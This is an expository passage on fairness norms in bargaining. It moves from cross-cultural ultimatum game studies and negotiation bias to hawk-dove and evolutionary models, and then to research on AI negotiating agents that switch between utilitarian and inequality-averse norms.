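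Most of the loss from offering 10 instead of 30 falls on the responders. A proposer who looks only at their own income would lose fairly little and might need many rounds to notice. The opposite mistake wastes less money. If someone used to Emory students offered 30 on Yasawa, they would earn at most 70 instead of 77, but at most about 15% of deals would fail, and the rest of the money would go to the responders.

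The illustration uses the most profitable offer on Yasawa, but the most common offer there was half, which no Emory student refused. Habits would clash more if a Tsimane proposer, used to offering 27%, met Gusii responders, whose minimum acceptable offer averages 38%. The proposer would have no reason to expect a refusal, since Tsimane responders accept far less than 27%.

### Disputes over what the offers mean

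Proposers in the first study generally offered more than the amount that would have maximised their income. A possible reason is *risk aversion*, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. But most groups would have to be extremely risk-averse for this to explain their offers. Even the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme case, would have had to value a 50% chance of $9 at four cents. In *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) report that the same chance would be worth about $3.80 at the level of risk aversion psychologists have measured in laboratory gambles. When the researchers offered gambles to the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania, both groups liked risk, and their choices didn't predict their offers.

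A more plausible explanation is that proposers didn't know what others would refuse. The researchers resampled their data to produce 1,000 possible rejection curves for each society. In six societies, the average offer was higher than even the most pessimistic of these curves would justify, though often only slightly. Proposers behaved as if they had guessed the highest offer anyone might refuse and offered slightly more. They may also have wanted to avoid the insult of a refusal. The data can't separate these motives, but either would lead a proposer to offer more to reduce the risk of refusal.

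Confusion about the game probably explains little of the variation in offers. The researchers tested players' understanding beforehand and excluded people who struggled. Among the Mapuche, players who understood the game better didn't make different offers. Hadza women who understood it better did offer more, so some low offers there may have been mistakes, although women in larger camps also offered more.

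Differences in how researchers presented the game are a more serious concern. One explained it to the Aché by comparing it to sharing meat, and another had people in Lamalera play for cigarettes to avoid the appearance of gambling. Barr and colleagues note that such differences in method caused much debate. The original team could reply that offers also differed when one researcher used the same procedure in different places. Henrich, for example, got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche and 48% from graduate students in Los Angeles. Large differences also remained in the second round, which used a common script and drew players at random from the adult population. Results for individual societies were less stable. The Au offered 43% in the first round and 44% in the second, but the Tsimane average fell from 37% to 27%.

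The fairness norm people apply can also depend on what kind of situation they think they are in. The Orma of Kenya recognised a different game, in which players contribute to a common fund, as a *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in that game, but wealth made no difference to their ultimatum offers. When students take a quiz to decide who gets to be the proposer, proposers offer less and responders accept less, presumably because the winner seems to have earned an advantage. The same person can therefore accept different splits of the same pot. The manufacturers' agents similarly disagree about whether buying more units earns a company a larger share of the discount.

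Some samples were very small, with ten pairs each for the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia. The researchers also chose societies for their variety, so the range of norms they found shows what is possible among humans, but not how often two typical trading partners would disagree.

### When different ideas of fairness meet

The main limit of these studies is that researchers almost always matched players within their own society. In the second round they told players that the other person came from the same village, workplace or town. The results therefore show that norms vary, but not what happens when people with different norms bargain. People might make allowances for a foreigner, or take offence more quickly.

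The one exception was Conambo, a community in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where the researcher paired Achuar and Quichua players at random. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, but the difference prevented almost no deals because responders were willing to take low offers. They refused only two of 29. However, that is a small sample, and the Achuar and Quichua there often intermarry, so they were hardly strangers.

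Experiments on failed negotiations come closer to measuring what people lose by disagreeing about fairness, although they use people from a single society. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of players the file from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One player represented each side, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Their pay depended on the result, and delay added legal costs for both. If they failed to settle, the result was whatever a judge had already decided from the same file.

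Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 72% settled, compared with 94% of the others. Both sides had read the same evidence and neither had private information, but the players who knew their roles while reading interpreted the evidence in their own favour. The experimenters decided when each pair learned its roles, so the timing must have caused the difference.

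Ideas of fairness may not have caused all of these failures to settle. Knowing their role affected both what players thought was a fair settlement and what they expected the judge to award. A player who expects to win in court has a selfish reason to turn down a settlement. Both judgments were biased in the same direction, so the experiment can't show exactly how many failures each caused. Players probably weren't bluffing when they made the biased predictions, since the experimenters paid a bonus for accurate ones.

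The bias is fairly easy to reduce. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same lawsuit and asked some players to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. This cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling players that people tend to be biased hadn't helped, apparently because they assumed the warning applied to the other side.

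Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) found a similar bias outside the laboratory. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, they asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own when setting pay. The unions' lists had higher average salaries than the boards', and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Both sides accepted that teachers should earn what teachers in similar districts earn, but they disagreed about which districts were similar. Two negotiators who share a fairness norm can therefore fail to reach a deal because each applies it in its own favor.

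## When tolerance pays and when holding out pays

Whether a principal does better with a tolerant or a strict agent depends mainly on how many partners will hold out rather than give way.

### The break-even point

When A and B share the server, A prefers the Nash solution, which gives it 50, to the egalitarian solution, which gives it 33.3. Suppose A's agent bargains once with each of many partners in B's position. A share *s* of them insist on the egalitarian split, which is better for B. A share *f* are flexible and accept either split. The rest accept only the Nash split, on principle. If A is flexible too, it and a flexible partner use each norm half the time, so A averages 41.7 with these partners.

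| Partner | Share of partners | A's payoff if strict | A's payoff if tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on the egalitarian split | *s* | 0 | 33.3 |
| Accepts either split | *f* | 50 | 41.7 |
| Accepts only the Nash split | 1 − *s* − *f* | 50 | 50 |

Averaged over all partners, a tolerant A gains 33.3*s* from deals it would otherwise lose and gives up 8.3*f* by accepting worse terms. Strictness is therefore better for A only if *f* is more than four times *s*. If 10% of partners insist on the egalitarian split, A should hold out only if more than 40% are flexible.

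In general, let *H* be the agent's payoff under the norm it prefers, *L* its payoff under the partner's norm, and *d* what it gets if the talks fail. Let *q* be the chance that two flexible agents use the partner's norm. Strictness pays if

*f* × *q* × (*H* − *L*) > *s* × (*L* − *d*).

The left side is what a strict agent gains from flexible partners, and the right side is what it loses when a partner won't compromise.

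The two sides of a negotiation can have different break-even points. For the larger manufacturer, *H* is 80 and *L* is 50, so a strict agent does better if *f* is more than 3.3 times *s*. For the smaller one, *H* is 50 and *L* is 20, so the threshold is 1.3. The smaller company has less to lose from a failed deal, so a strict agent is less risky for it.

A's threshold also depends on what it gets if the deal fails. If A could rent computing time elsewhere and earn 20, the threshold would fall from 4 to 1.6. If failing to get the server would instead stop a project and cost A 50, so that *d* is −50, the threshold would rise to 10.

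The formula assumes that flexible partners recognise a strict agent and give way immediately. It also assumes that A can't tell strict and flexible partners apart in advance. If A could, it would do better than under either policy by insisting with flexible partners and yielding to strict ones. The least realistic assumption is that *s* and *f* stay the same whatever A does, because the partners' builders also have to choose between tolerance and holding out.

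### Strictness pays while others yield

Now let both sides choose. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B strict | B tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | 50, 25 |
| **A tolerant** | 33.3, 33.3 | 41.7, 29.2 |

Each side does best by being strict if the other is tolerant and tolerant if the other is strict. Game theorists call this a *hawk-dove game*, after a model of animals competing for food. A hawk takes the food from a dove, but two hawks injure each other. Unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, strictness stops being the better choice once enough others adopt it.

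Suppose all agents belong to one population and each is in A's position half the time and in B's the other half. A strict agent insists on whichever norm favours its current position. It averages 41.7 with a tolerant partner and nothing with a strict one. A tolerant agent averages 35.4 with a tolerant partner and 29.2 with a strict one. The two kinds earn the same when about 18% of the population is strict, and this mix is stable. Above that share, strict agents meet each other so often that they earn less than tolerant ones, so some principals will switch to tolerance. Below it, strict agents earn more and their number grows.

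If a failed deal is worth nothing and flexible agents use each norm half the time, the stable share of strict agents is

(*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*),

with *H* and *L* averaged over the two positions. At 18%, only about 3% of meetings fail. The damage grows quickly as the norms move apart. If two agents divide a pot of 100 and each insists on 80 when strict, the stable share is 60%. Then 36% of meetings fail, and agents average 32 each, though they would average 50 if everyone were tolerant.

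The outcome changes if one population is always in A's position and another is always in B's. A's agents do equally well by insisting or yielding when one in five of B's agents is strict, and B's agents do when one in seven of A's is. This balance is unstable. If slightly more than one in five of B's agents insist, A's agents do better by yielding, which makes insisting better for B's agents, until every B agent insists and every A agent yields. A small shift in the other direction can end with every A agent insisting and every B agent yielding. Neither shift can happen in a single population, because every additional strict agent is also another strict partner for the rest.

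Once one side has yielded completely, no deals fail. But which norm wins depends on where the process started, and the losing side may still think the winning norm is unfair.

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) found both patterns in people. Their players earned money continuously during 120-second periods and could change strategy at any time. When all the players belonged to one population, play came close to the predicted mix. When they were divided into two populations with the same payoffs, play moved clearly towards the unequal outcome in which one side insists and the other yields.

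Many markets fall between these extremes. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann give the example of traders who deal with both people from their own village and visitors. Benndorf and colleagues varied the amount of contact between two groups and identified three possible patterns, one of which appears in neither standard model. In the server example, an intermediate pattern can arise if members of both groups take each position equally often. When less than half of meetings are between the groups, both groups settle at 18% strict. At 60%, one group becomes entirely tolerant and the other settles at about 44% strict. Above 82%, the second group becomes entirely strict.

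A procurement market where some companies' agents always buy and others' always sell resembles the two-population case. A strict buying agent might do well there for years because sellers have learned to yield, then fail when it enters a market where sellers expect buyers to yield.

### When another partner is available

An outside option is often just the chance of a deal with somebody else, so its value depends on how long that deal would take to find and how good it is likely to be. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, showed that a job seeker who receives one offer at a time and knows how offers are distributed does best by setting a single critical value, rejecting any offer below it and accepting any offer above it.

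Let *R* be this lowest acceptable offer, or *reservation value*, and let *X* be the next offer. The *discount factor*, *δ*, is how much a payoff one round later is worth relative to the same payoff now. If waiting has no other cost,

*R* = *δ* × E[max(*R*, *X*)],

where E means the average over possible offers. After refusing an offer, the agent waits one round and then either takes the next offer or keeps searching, whichever is better. At *R*, the agent is indifferent between accepting and waiting.

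Suppose A's offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 50. The formula becomes

*R* = *δ*(*R*² − 40*R* + 2500)/60.

With a discount factor of 0.9, *R* is 34.8. A should refuse roughly half of all offers and will see two on average before accepting one. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting for the average offer of 35 is worth 17.5, which is less than the worst possible offer, so A should accept everything. At 0.99, *R* rises to 44.8 and A will see nearly six offers on average.

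A patient agent can therefore look strict without having any fairness norm. At a discount factor of 0.9, A should turn down the egalitarian payoff of 33.3 because it can expect to do better elsewhere. People also appear to respond to alternatives. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of research on why people accept or refuse offers, lists having a favourable option elsewhere among the factors associated with refusing unfair offers.

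If the agent loses a fixed amount for each new offer, rather than losing value through delay, it should keep searching only while the expected improvement from one more offer exceeds that amount. With the same range of offers and a loss of 5 per offer, *R* is 32.7, so A should now accept 33.3. With a loss of 15 per offer, it should accept anything.

A fairness norm affects an agent's decisions only if it sets a minimum above *R*. McCall makes the same point about minimum wages. A legal minimum has no effect if it is below the job seeker's critical value, but a higher one removes offers the job seeker would have taken and lengthens the search. If *R* is 34.8, a fairness minimum of 33.3 changes nothing. A minimum of 50 would rule out practically every offer, and A would search forever.

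Overestimating the market also makes an agent search too long. Suppose A believes that offers run from 30 to 60 when they really run from 20 to 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will hold out for 43.1 and see more than four offers on average instead of two. Its search is then worth 31.4, compared with 34.8 under the best policy and 31.5 if it took the first offer. If A underestimates offers by the same amount, it will settle for 26.7, and its search will be worth 33.5. In this example, A loses nearly three times as much by overestimating offers as by underestimating them. McCall suggests revising the estimate as offers arrive, which would correct both mistakes.

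McCall's model treats offers as random draws, but a real partner that knows A's reservation value is 34.8 has no reason to offer 40. Economists and biologists have studied which demands survive when partners respond to them, using models in which successful strategies spread through imitation, learning or inheritance.

### How one split becomes a convention

In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young proposed a model of how a society settles on one way of dividing things. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, describe the players as boundedly rational people who meet repeatedly and choose the best reply to the recent history of play. One player from each of two populations makes a demand, as in the Nash demand game, after seeing a sample of the other side's past demands. If every sample shows an 80–20 split, everyone keeps playing 80–20, and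 the same is true of any other efficient split.

Young then added rare, random mistakes. Suppose the convention is 80–20 and a few players on the weaker side demand 21 by mistake. A player on the stronger side who expects this with probability *e* averages 80(1 − *e*) by still demanding 80, or gets 79 for certain by demanding 79, so it gives way once *e* exceeds 1 in 80. If players on the stronger side mistakenly demand 81, those on the weaker side give way only once *e* exceeds 1 in 20, because 1 is a larger share of 20 than of 80. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to push the convention towards equality than away from it, until it reaches 50–50, where both sides have the same threshold for giving way.

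In the long run, the society spends most of its time at the Nash solution, which is a 50–50 split when the payoff is money. If one side looks at larger samples of past deals, it takes more mistakes to change its behavior, so it gets a larger share. But an unequal convention can last a long time when mistakes are rare. Separate markets can have different conventions, and agents that learned in different markets will then make incompatible demands.

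The Nash solution's success also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* notes that earlier work found either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes the norm when the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much the person loses by it. If people make mistakes less often when they would lose more, and tend to err in their own favour, the egalitarian solution becomes the norm instead. In the paper's experiments, people's departures from the best reply depended on payoffs, which counts against the simplest version of Young's model. So evolutionary models, like the axioms, don't settle which bargaining solution is right.

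Sáez-Martí and Weibull raise the further problem that a player who anticipates the other side's best reply could have an advantage over one who only looks at the past. Young's players never anticipate replies, but a capable negotiating agent might.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, deals more directly with the choice between strictness and tolerance. He compares obstinate agents, which make the same demand whatever their opponent does, with sophisticated agents, which adapt to what they expect from their opponent. When everyone knows the size of the pot, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every pot ends up divided equally. These agents can reach agreement with each other because their demands add up to exactly the whole pot. Greedier agents get nothing from them, whereas adaptable agents yield to greedy ones and so help them survive.

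In a sufficiently unpredictable environment, adaptable agents also survive, partly because fixed demands become risky. For example, two agents that each demand 50 will fail to agree if the pot is 80. But Ellingsen finds that the presence of flexible agents then encourages greedy demands, so some negotiations break down.

Strictness works so well in the predictable case because everyone can see what half is. Half is unclear to the agents sharing the server because equal hours and equal gains are different splits, and each agent can insist on a different one.

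### Reputation and repeated dealing

In a single anonymous ultimatum game, a responder who refuses a low offer only loses money. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) tested whether refusing could earn a responder more if other players heard about it. They simulated 100 players, each with a fixed offer to make as proposer and a fixed minimum to accept as responder. Players who earned more left more offspring, which inherited both numbers with small random changes. When players knew nothing about each other's past, offers and minimums both fell close to zero.

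The researchers then let a fraction of the population learn of each accepted deal. Proposers made their usual offer unless they knew that the responder had accepted less, in which case they offered the lower amount. They also occasionally tried a smaller offer. When enough players heard about each deal, offers and minimums rose to nearly half. A player that accepted a low offer made money in that round but got worse offers later.

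A simpler version with only two possible offers, 40 and 20, shows why information about what responders accept matters. Selfish players offer 20 and accept it, fair players offer 40 and refuse 20, and pushovers offer 40 but accept 20. Without information, fair players and pushovers do equally well against each other, so the number of pushovers can grow by chance. Selfish players profit from them and eventually take over. If proposers learn to offer known pushovers 10 less, fair players earn more than pushovers and displace them. In a population of only selfish and fair players, the selfish ones then win only if they make up more than 70% of it at the start.

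The equal-split result depends on a restriction. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which a player's offer and minimum add to no more than the pot, reasoning that nobody should demand more as a responder than they keep as a proposer. They acknowledge that without this rule, proposers would offer almost everything when levels of information are high. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, call the restriction arbitrary and say it is the only reason offers stop at half.

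Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, removed the restriction and gave proposers a fixed chance of seeing the responder's minimum. As that chance rose, so did average minimums and offers, even offers from proposers who couldn't see the minimum. When proposers could always see it, the advantage passed to the responder. Reputation explains why refusing low offers can be advantageous, but not why half should be the limit. Akdeniz and van Veelen suspect that proposers can commit themselves more easily than responders can, which would keep offers from going above half.

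The models predict that if refusing could only hurt the responder, the most common minimum acceptable offer would be zero, and higher minimums would be progressively rarer. But in pooled data from eight studies of people, more had minimums between 25% and 50% of the pot than below 25%. This is strong evidence against explaining refusals as mistakes, though it doesn't prove that reputation is the cause.

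So strictness gains A's agent little unless partners can see it. Let *v* be the chance that a flexible partner recognises a strict A and gives way. If the partner doesn't give way, it proposes each norm half the time, and A refuses the egalitarian one. Overall, A averages 50*v* + 25(1 − *v*) with flexible partners. Even if no partner is strict, this beats the tolerant agent's 41.7 only when *v* is more than two-thirds. A strict agent therefore has an interest in publishing its minimum. But partners have reason to doubt such announcements, because an agent with a low minimum gains by hiding it and claiming to be strict.

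A reputation for tolerance can also lower an agent's payoff. If flexible partners know that A will accept 33.3, they can all insist on the egalitarian split. A then loses 16.7 with each of them instead of 8.3, and strictness earns A more than tolerance once *f* is more than twice *s*. An agent could limit this loss by accepting the partner's norm only some of the time, so that partners no longer gain by insisting on it.

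Holding out can be worthwhile in repeated dealings, even against a partner that refuses at first. Suppose A and B share a server every week and B will give way after *n* refusals. A gives up 33.3 in each of those *n* weeks to gain 16.7 in every later one. Ignoring discounting, A gains overall only if the relationship lasts more than three times as long as the standoff. If the relationship continues indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.9, A should be willing to hold out for up to three weeks and B, by the same calculation, for up to two. But if each expects the other to give way first, both can lose several weeks' use of the server and gain nothing. One refusal can be a useful test of whether a partner will give way, but further refusals make sense only with evidence that it will.

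### When agents can choose their partners

In 2011, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard offered a different explanation for equal splits, one that doesn't require players to remember who refused what. As Debove and colleagues describe it, a player who refuses an offer can play the same game with someone else, with an equal chance of being proposer or responder. If the players always divide the whole pot of 100, they average 50 each. A responder should therefore refuse any offer worth less than the chance to start again, which is worth 50 times the discount factor. The lowest acceptable offer is 45 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 25 with a discount factor of 0.5. The closer the discount factor is to 1, the less players lose by waiting and the closer the split is to 50–50. The lowest acceptable offer is McCall's reservation value, except that here the players' own behaviour determines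 the offers available elsewhere.

The argument relies on everyone having the same chance of being proposer next time. Debove and colleagues dropped this assumption in simulations where some individuals were strong, others were weak, and the strong always proposed to the weak. Strong individuals began by offering nothing. Their offers rose to nearly half when new partners were easy to find, but stayed very low when they were hard to find. Near-equal splits evolved even when only 5% of the population was weak, because a weak individual could refuse a bad offer and wait for another weak partner.

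Holding out works only if strong individuals can't prevent weak ones from dealing with each other. Debove and colleagues say that fairness could not evolve in their model if the strong could force others to deal with them. A dominant company that stops its suppliers from selling elsewhere would have that power, so a strict agent that does well in an open market could do badly in a market that such a company controls.

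Partner choice can also produce unequal splits. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (2017), the same researchers simulated 500 individuals, half of whom could on average produce twice as much as the others. Each pair shared its combined output, with productive individuals contributing 2 and less productive ones 1. When changing partners was easy, productive individuals got two-thirds of what they made with a less productive partner. Two productive individuals can make 4 and take 2 each, so neither has a reason to accept less than 2 out of 3 with a less productive partner. The less productive partner can get 1 by working with someone like itself, so it shouldn't accept less than 1. When changing partners was hard, whoever controlled the division kept most of the output.

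The same reasoning might settle the manufacturers' dispute. Suppose any two companies could order together and get a discount proportional to their combined volume. Two companies the size of the larger one would save $80,000 each, while two the size of the smaller one would save $20,000 each. If partners were easy to find, the larger company could reasonably hold out for $80,000 and the smaller one should accept $20,000. But if these two companies can order only with each other, neither has a better alternative, and the argument doesn't support splitting the savings by volume.

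In the simulation, everyone knows exactly how each potential partner divides output. Anyone can also meet anyone else, whereas real traders often know only a few possible partners. Both conditions make it easier for fair dealers to find each other.

DeScioli (2013) objects to this theory as an account of human fairness. If fairness came from people's outside options, they should regard the terms set by supply and demand as fair, but they often don't. Competition might still push agents towards those terms, but the objection means that a principal could think a deal unfair even after its agent has correctly worked out that no other partner would offer more.

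## Agents that switch between fairness norms

An agent can start with the fairness norm it prefers and switch to another after seeing how its partner behaves. Stastny and colleagues built agents that do this. Earlier researchers had studied bargaining between learning agents that trained together, but Stastny and colleagues trained theirs separately and gave them different norms, so they could directly measure how much worse agents do when their norms clash and how much switching helps.

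### Four games

In the study's simplest bargaining game, described earlier, the agents choose between B, the utilitarian option, which pays (4, 1), and S, the egalitarian option, which pays (2, 2). The agents played this game repeatedly, as they did the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The other two games take place on a grid. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best overall if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each can gain a point by taking one.

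Stastny and colleagues designed an asymmetric version in which two coins appear at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. The Disagreement coin is red or blue, and only the player of that colour can take it. Always going for Cooperation coins produces the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Under a norm based on both total payoff and equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

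| Game | Temptation to defect | Conflict over the split |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated B and S | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

### Two ways to train cooperative agents

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method for training agents without giving them a norm. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners took coins of either colour.

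The other method needs an explicit norm. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced it by adapting tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as defecting. The agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the two players' total payoff, and a selfish one. During play, it estimates how much more the partner gained from each action than it would have gained from the cooperative policy's choice, and adds these gains to a running total called the *debit*. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

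With the earlier payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner raises its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting once. Each round of mutual defection gives it 2 less than mutual cooperation would, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make the defection unprofitable.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that every cooperative policy divides the gains in the same way. They recognised that agents would otherwise also have to agree on a split, but left that problem to others. They also pointed out that a builder could train the cooperative policy on a different objective. Stastny and colleagues did this, training some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to maximise the total minus *β* times the gap between the players' recent payoffs. In one round of the B and S game, B gives a total of 5 with a gap of 3, and S gives a total of 4 with no gap, so the second norm, which is inequality-averse,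 favours S if *β* is more than a third. Stastny and colleagues also made punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's payoff.

### What different norms cost

To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers scored each outcome under every norm *w* used in that game and kept the highest result:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(disagreement)] / [*w*(best outcome) − *w*(disagreement)]

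In the B and S game, a mismatch scores 0 and matching on either option scores 1, because each option is the best outcome under one of the norms. The score measures whether the agents cooperated, regardless of whose norm they followed.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated in the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same norm did slightly worse than pairs that had trained together, and agents with different norms did much worse. These are the scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, including agents that could switch between both norms:

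| First player's norms | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequality-averse | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed when the first player was utilitarian and the second inequality-averse, but not when the norms were reversed. This is probably because the first player gains more from the Cooperation coins. A utilitarian first player treats it as defection when the second player takes Disagreement coins, and punishes it. When the norms are reversed, the second player never takes the extra coins that the first player would have allowed, so the first player has nothing to punish.

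The LOLA results for this game are weaker evidence because nearly all the LOLA agents learned something close to an egalitarian policy. The researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian agents "utilitarian", and pairing the two kinds caused little additional failure.

The analysis also excluded LOLA runs in which neither agent had learned to pick up coins, and runs in which tit-for-tat agents trained to be utilitarian in the B and S game had learned the egalitarian outcome instead. Excluding these runs made the comparison between norms cleaner, but a company that trains a negotiating agent may not notice that the agent has learned a different norm from the one intended.

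### How the switching agent works

An agent with a single norm can't respond sensibly to a partner with a different one. If it plays B and its partner plays S, the partner earns 0 instead of 1, so the debit goes down. The agent sees nothing to punish and has no other cooperative policy to try, so it keeps playing B and earning nothing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, by contrast, the partner gains by taking Disagreement coins, so the agent punishes it.

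Stastny and colleagues' solution was to give the agent a set of norms. They call a policy that can follow different norms in different circumstances *norm-adaptive*. Theirs works as follows:

1. The agent picks a norm from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates according to it.
2. If it detects that the partner is merely following a different norm, it draws again from the set.
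3. If it detects real defection, it punishes, as in the original algorithm.

The order of the last two steps matters because the same action can look like defection under one norm and cooperation under another. An agent that punished first would hurt a partner that was trying to cooperate, and the partner might then retaliate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes agents that judge each other's intentions from actions that sometimes go wrong. When one agent retaliated by mistake, the other correctly recognised the hostility and retaliated too. The same mistake did less damage against simple tit-for-tat, which forms no beliefs about intentions.

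Checking norms first partly protects a greedy partner, which can take as many Disagreement coins as the inequality-averse norm allows even if it doesn't value equality.

If two flexible agents always changed to the other norm after a mismatch, they would swap norms and mismatch forever. Drawing the new norm at random also prevents this failure. *NestRL* (2026) describes a similar danger in teams of humans and AI agents, where both sides keep adapting and may never settle on a convention. With random draws from two norms, each attempt has an even chance of a match, so agents that check after every round lose one round on average. With ten norms they would lose nine, which is why Stastny and colleagues suggest giving a higher probability to norms that partners are likely to follow.

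An agent can also draw its favourite norm more often. Suppose the first player in the B and S game picks the utilitarian norm 80% of the time. With a flexible partner that draws evenly, it ends up on B in 80% of cases and averages 3.6 a round once they settle, compared with 3 if it also drew evenly. But with a partner that accepts only S, it wastes four rounds on average, compared with one if it drew evenly. If a flexible second player favours S just as strongly, they settle on B only half the time and lose about two rounds before settling, so both would have done better to draw evenly.

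### Whether accepting another norm can hurt

In the B and S experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no norm in common. Flexible agents adopted a strict partner's norm, so, ignoring the rounds lost on the way, the payoffs per round are:

| First player accepts | Second player accepts B only | Second player accepts S only | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
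| S only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Accepting a second norm can leave an agent worse off, contrary to Stastny and colleagues' claim that replacing a single norm with a set that contains it is a weak Pareto improvement (one that leaves neither side worse off). In the table, the claim holds when the partner is strict. A first player that starts with B and adds S goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2) against a partner that accepts only S, and stays at (4, 1) against one that accepts only B. But against a flexible partner, the first player's payoff drops from 4 to 3, while the partner's rises from 1 to 1.5. By the earlier break-even formula, the first player does better to accept only B if flexible partners are more than twice as common as partners that insist on S.

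The claim also assumes that the partner's set is fixed. But a second player that would have settled for 1 can get 2 by refusing B, once it knows that the first player accepts S. The first player's loss is still limited, because it never has to accept a worse deal than the worst one its own norms allow.

The asymmetric Coin Game scores provide another check, with twelve comparisons between an agent with one norm and the same agent with a second norm added. Adding the norm raised the score in six cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. The biggest increases, from 0.12 to 0.91 and from 0.12 to 0.69, were in the pairing that had failed. The biggest drop, from 0.82 to 0.69, came when a utilitarian second player facing a utilitarian partner also became willing to follow the inequality-averse norm. That player may have lost time on a norm it didn't need, or misread its partner. Stastny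 and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, flexibility in this game seems to raise scores a great deal when agents disagree, and to lower them slightly otherwise.

A better algorithm could reduce those losses but couldn't make a fully cooperative agent unexploitable. Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how well two agents can do together if each sticks to a policy that is in equilibrium under its own norm. In the B and S game, suppose the first player follows the utilitarian norm and the second the egalitarian one. Even with perfect communication, the first can't get more than 2 a round, because the best reply to an egalitarian partner is to play S, and the second can't get more than 1, because the best reply to a utilitarian partner is to play B.

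The switching agent gives 2 to a partner that insists on S. Any first-player policy that gives such a partner more than 1 also gives a partner that had been content with B a reason to insist on S. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims to train negotiators that reach mutually beneficial deals without being exploitable. No training method can fully achieve both goals with partners whose norms conflict in this way.

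Agents can also do far worse than the limit. Suppose each player punishes any departure from its own norm, the first by playing B forever and the second by playing S forever. Once both are punishing, neither gets anything from then on. Each policy is still optimal for its own norm, because agents that share the norm never trigger the punishment.

### Working out which norm a partner follows

The switching agents knew exactly what every outcome was worth to their partners. Real negotiators rarely know this, and their partners can lie about it. If the second player in the B and S game claimed that S was worth 4 to it instead of 2, the total for S would appear to be 6, and even a strictly utilitarian partner would switch from B to S. The agents also chose from a short list of norms that the researchers had written. A switching agent might treat a purchasing agent that divides savings by volume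 as a defector, because that rule isn't on the list.

Even with known payoffs, a partner's behaviour can be ambiguous. A second player that insists on S may be egalitarian or may just want 2 instead of 1. If it also picked S in the first player's position, where S lowers its payoff by 2, that would be stronger evidence that it is egalitarian.

More data doesn't always reveal why an agent refuses an offer. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example based on the ultimatum game. Suppose a responder has always refused offers below 20 out of 100. It may dislike unfair offers, or it may be building a reputation that will bring better offers later. In one version, dislike accounts for 15 of the 20 and reputation for 5. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Both versions predict the same behaviour in every game observed so far.

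The difference matters when the proposer meets the responder in a game that both know is the last. The responder no longer has a reputation to protect, so it will accept anything above 15 in the first version and anything above 5 in the second. A proposer that is 90% sure of the second version expects about 85.5 from offering just over 5, and about 85 from offering just over 15. It therefore makes the lower offer, and if the first version is true, the responder rejects it and both get nothing. No number of earlier games could have corrected the proposer's belief. Clifton suggests choosing an agent's initial assumptions carefully and having it weigh every explanation that fits the data. A proposer that gave the two versions equal odds would have offered just over 15, and the responder would have accepted.

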